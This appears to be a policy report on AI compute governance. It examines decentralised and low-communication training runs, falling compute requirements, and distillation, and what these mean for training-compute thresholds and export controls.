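Low-communication training lets groups of chips work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group calculates the total difference between its starting weights and its new ones.
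4. The groups average those differences, apply the result to the model, and start again from the new copy.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used eight groups to match the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the groups in the 10-billion-parameter example exchanged results every 500 steps, and each step took ten seconds, they would train for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 160, so communication would take about 3% of the total time.

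Developers can also shrink the update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This reduced the update for a 72-billion-parameter model to about 2 gigabytes. Groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent 70 seconds on each exchange.

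The connections were probably faster than those in most homes. The stated download limit was 500 megabits per second. At that speed, one server would need more than ten minutes to fetch 20 such updates. The limit may have applied to each of the server's eight chips.

Training this way is less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight hurts the model about as much as reducing its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a single data center for the same result. Nobody has tested the method near that scale.

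Large companies can avoid most of this loss because they can afford private fiber between their sites. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on some 3,000 chips in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, and reported more than 96% of the speed it achieved at one site. OpenAI and Google have also trained leading models across several data centers, mainly because power is limited at any one site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

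Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend the term "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised training" when many contributors supply the machines and no central organisation is in charge. A distributed run by Google is easy to attribute, and each site is large enough to find. A threshold is harder to enforce on decentralised runs.

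### What scattered machines have trained

The runs below are the main ones carried out over ordinary internet connections. Where the developer gave no FLOP total, the figure is a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data.

| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Machines | Compute of a leading model, compared with this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
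| INTELLECT-1, November 2024 | 10 billion | 6e22 | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | About 800 times |
| INTELLECT-2, May 2025 | 32 billion | Later training only | More than 800 machines of various kinds | Not comparable |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9e23 | Approved participants, probably with data-center chips | About 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8e23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time, with at least eight B200s each | About 1,000 times |
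| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1e22 | Up to about 60 outside machines at a time, mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus the operator's own | About 16,000 times |

The INTELLECT-1 comparison uses an outside estimate of 5e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra. The other comparisons use an estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Training compute for leading models has probably grown since then, so the true gaps for the 2026 runs are likely wider.

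Most of this computing power came from data-center chips. Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B, but they needed a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. A group that trains a whole copy of a model also needs a lot of memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience takes 640 gigabytes, which is all the memory of 20 RTX 5090s.

The start-up Pluralis Research got around the memory limit by dividing its model into seven stages and giving each machine only one. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part. Of these, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), 22% had the L40S, a data-center card, and the rest had workstation cards. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

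Even these machines were rarely ordinary gaming computers. Avraham and colleagues report that the typical one had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a gamer needs. After Pluralis opened the run to the public, it supplied 44 machines itself, about two-fifths of the total at any one time.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving a finished model with reinforcement learning. Most of the machines only generated answers, which takes less memory and communication than updating the model. Together, they used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. This division of work makes reinforcement learning easier to spread across scattered machines than a model's original training.

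Nous Research, the start-up that organised Consilience, had earlier trained a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from several cloud companies. 0G Labs (2026) makes a rival claim to the record for size. Its press release describes a 107-billion-parameter model trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. But the size of a training run also depends on how many tokens the model learns from. If this model had learned from only 100 billion tokens, its training would have taken about 6.4e22 FLOP, less than a seventh of Covenant-72B's total.

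Models trained on scattered machines have improved. On MMLU, a test where guessing gives 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2% for an unfinished version of Consilience, 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 67.1% for Covenant-72B. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size to Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. Scattered machines can therefore train a competent model, but one that scores about the same as a model Meta released in July 2023.

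### How far these runs could grow

The existing runs are tiny by the standards of the rules. About 160 H100s in one building could have done Covenant-72B's computing in 90 days. Twenty contributors with eight B200s each have a combined TPP of about 5.8 million. Even if all those chips had been in one foreign data center and served only Chinese companies, they would have been below the November 2026 rule's threshold, though the 50% test might still have applied. Pluralis-8B took as much computing as 22 or 23 H100s could do in 40 days.

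Decentralised training is still a concern mainly because it is growing so fast. By Epoch AI's count, the compute used in decentralised projects rose 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models rose about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Growth has slowed in the newest runs. Training compute rose eightfold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, which only matches the growth rate of the leading models. A handful of runs can't establish a new trend, but the earlier growth started from almost nothing and was bound to slow.

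Epoch AI thinks recruiting enough machines will be harder than connecting them. It uses two other projects as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their home computers, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and spending the same amount on AI hardware could support a training run of 3e27 FLOP.

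These comparisons are loose. Protein simulation is a different kind of computing, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model. But Covenant-72B also paid its contributors, and Bitcoin shows how much equipment such payments can attract. Even the lower figure is twice the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that decentralised runs will reach the frontier this decade, but they could still exceed some legal thresholds.

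### Who could be checked

The usual checks catch little when training has no single buyer, landlord or large site. Each contributor to Covenant-72B could have bought one server legally and plugged it in at a different address. Kryś and colleagues also warn that a government could not shut down a truly decentralised network, because its members could replace any machine the government took offline.

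Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computing in general, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. His argument is convincing for small models but less so for leading ones, which still need enormous amounts of hardware and power, wherever the developer puts the hardware.

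The decentralised runs so far have had organisers. Pluralis ran a single service that decided which machines could join, checked their software and gave them short-lived credentials. The company could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Covenant-72B used a validator to select contributions, and its participants exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. A government could have questioned the operators of these services.

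These projects were also public, since a project that needs strangers' computers has to advertise. Pluralis published a live dashboard, received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208. Anyone training a model secretly would have to give up most of this help and rely on a few trusted partners' machines. But the organiser of such a run could be in a country that doesn't cooperate, and Pluralis has published its software.

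Low-communication training is therefore more worrying when one customer splits a run among cloud accounts. Ten companies with 400 H100s each would not need volunteers, though they would lose some efficiency. If the factor of 1.5 for eight groups also held for ten, they would need about 111 days instead of 74 to train a model as good as one trained with 1e25 FLOP in a single data center.

Network traffic would also be weaker evidence against them. With Covenant-72B's compression, the update for a 100-billion-parameter model would shrink from about 200 gigabytes to less than 3, and each group would send one every 20 minutes or so. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 38 minutes, and developers can vary the interval. Traffic logs could still help confirm a suspicion, but they are less likely to raise one, so a regulator would depend more on finding the common owner.

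Scattered training requires no less computing than ordinary training, and companies with large data centers can adopt any useful technique that a start-up invents, so Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that checks on chips have become useless. They suggest giving more weight in export controls to memory bandwidth and the links inside a server. They also see benefits in scattered training, such as cheaper access to AI and the use of private data that never leaves its owner's machine.

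Prime Intellect's choices suggest that scattered training is still a handicap. Epoch AI reports that the company trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

### The same ability from less computing

Even if scattered training runs never matched the largest runs in size, they could reach today's leading abilities as training methods improved. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. This means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year, with a plausible range from just under two to just over five. A later Epoch AI estimate based on benchmark scores was a factor of about six a year, but it was very uncertain.

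The researcher Aaron Scher asked in 2025 how quickly other developers catch up with a score that some model has already achieved. His rough estimates were between 16 and 60 times a year. If an ability takes 1e26 FLOP today, the estimates have very different implications for three years from now:

| Fall per year | Fall over three years | Compute then needed | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
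| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7e24 FLOP | About 1,200 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6e23 FLOP | About 150 |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4e22 FLOP | 8 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6e20 FLOP | 1, for about two weeks |

At the second rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model as capable as one that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today. At the third, the compute used for Pluralis-8B would be enough. A legal threshold of 1e26 FLOP would still cover the world's largest training runs, but it would miss nearly everyone who reproduced that capability later.

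The highest rates probably can't continue for three years across all abilities. Catching up is easier than leading, because later developers know which methods worked and can train on text that better models produced. They can also prepare their models for well-known tests, so reaching a given score can take less compute than gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones, so a reduction in compute measured at a leading company may not carry over to a small run. The lowest rate seems the safest for planning, but even at that rate, the required compute falls to less than a twentieth in three years.

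### Distillation and heavier use of finished models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions, with most of the reasoning written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 1e19 FLOP with the chips running at 40% of peak speed. The trained model beat a reasoning model that OpenAI had released months earlier on some competition mathematics.

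The figure leaves out almost all the computing behind the result. Training the original 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5e24 FLOP, and Google had trained the model that supplied the reasoning. Distillation still depends on large training runs, but it lets someone else benefit from them with hardware that no threshold would catch.

Customer records from the company that runs the better model may be more useful here than records of chip sales. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Identity checks on users might have made that harder, but they wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

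Lawmakers have tried to count some of this compute. The EU AI Act's recitals count compute used to generate synthetic training data and to adapt a model before release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from very large ones if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Muennighoff's experiment used about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $20 at late-2024 rental prices.

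Compute used after training can also improve a model's performance without adding to its training total. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model making 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses about 2e18 FLOP. Even at 10% of peak speed, this equals less than six hours of one H100's time.

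Letting a small model attempt a problem many times helps most when the user can recognise a correct answer, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or fails. This doesn't make the small model equal to a large one at everything, but some of the dangers that concern governments, such as finding software flaws, involve answers that can be checked this way. A threshold on training compute doesn't count the computing power used for these attempts.

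### Whether to lower the thresholds

The argument for lowering thresholds is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers less each year. If it falls threefold a year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 1e25 to about 3.7e23 FLOP by late 2029 to keep covering the same level of ability. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the figure as methods and hardware improve. A threshold of 3.7e23 FLOP would also cover a training run the size of Covenant-72B's, so organisers of decentralised runs that large would have to report them.

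The practical objection is the number of developers involved. About 120 H100s, or 15 servers, can do 3.7e23 FLOP in 90 days. Many universities and small companies could rent that much, and a regulator would have to examine them all or ignore most of their reports. More models pass even the existing thresholds every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

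Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that more efficient training helps the largest developers too, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first. A government that watched them closely could learn about the danger and prepare defences before smaller developers caught up. This is a good reason to worry less about latecomers and concentrate on the largest training runs, but only if somebody acts on the warning. If the computing power needed to catch up fell 16-fold each year, there would be little time to do so.

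If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as fast as the higher estimates suggest, regulators can't keep up by lowering the threshold. At a sixteenfold fall each year, the European threshold would have to drop to about 2.4e21 FLOP in three years. A single H100 can do that much computation in less than two and a half months, and no regulator could check everyone who has one.

Governments could also raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, so that it always covers about the same number of developers. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That suits a government that wants early warning from the leading companies, but it would need other tools for smaller developers, such as tests of what a model can do. The AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk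 even when its training compute is below the threshold.

Export controls have a somewhat different problem, because they are partly meant to preserve a lead. If leading companies keep increasing their compute, a Chinese company limited to a fixed number of chips falls further behind them, even as its own models improve. The November 2026 threshold could then preserve the lead without changing.

It would do much less to stop a company from gaining a particular ability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then three years from now the 757 H100s just below the threshold could match what takes about 6e25 FLOP today, three times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. To prevent that, BIS would have to lower the limit to 28 H100s, or fewer than four servers, and almost any sizeable rental to a Chinese company would then need a licence.
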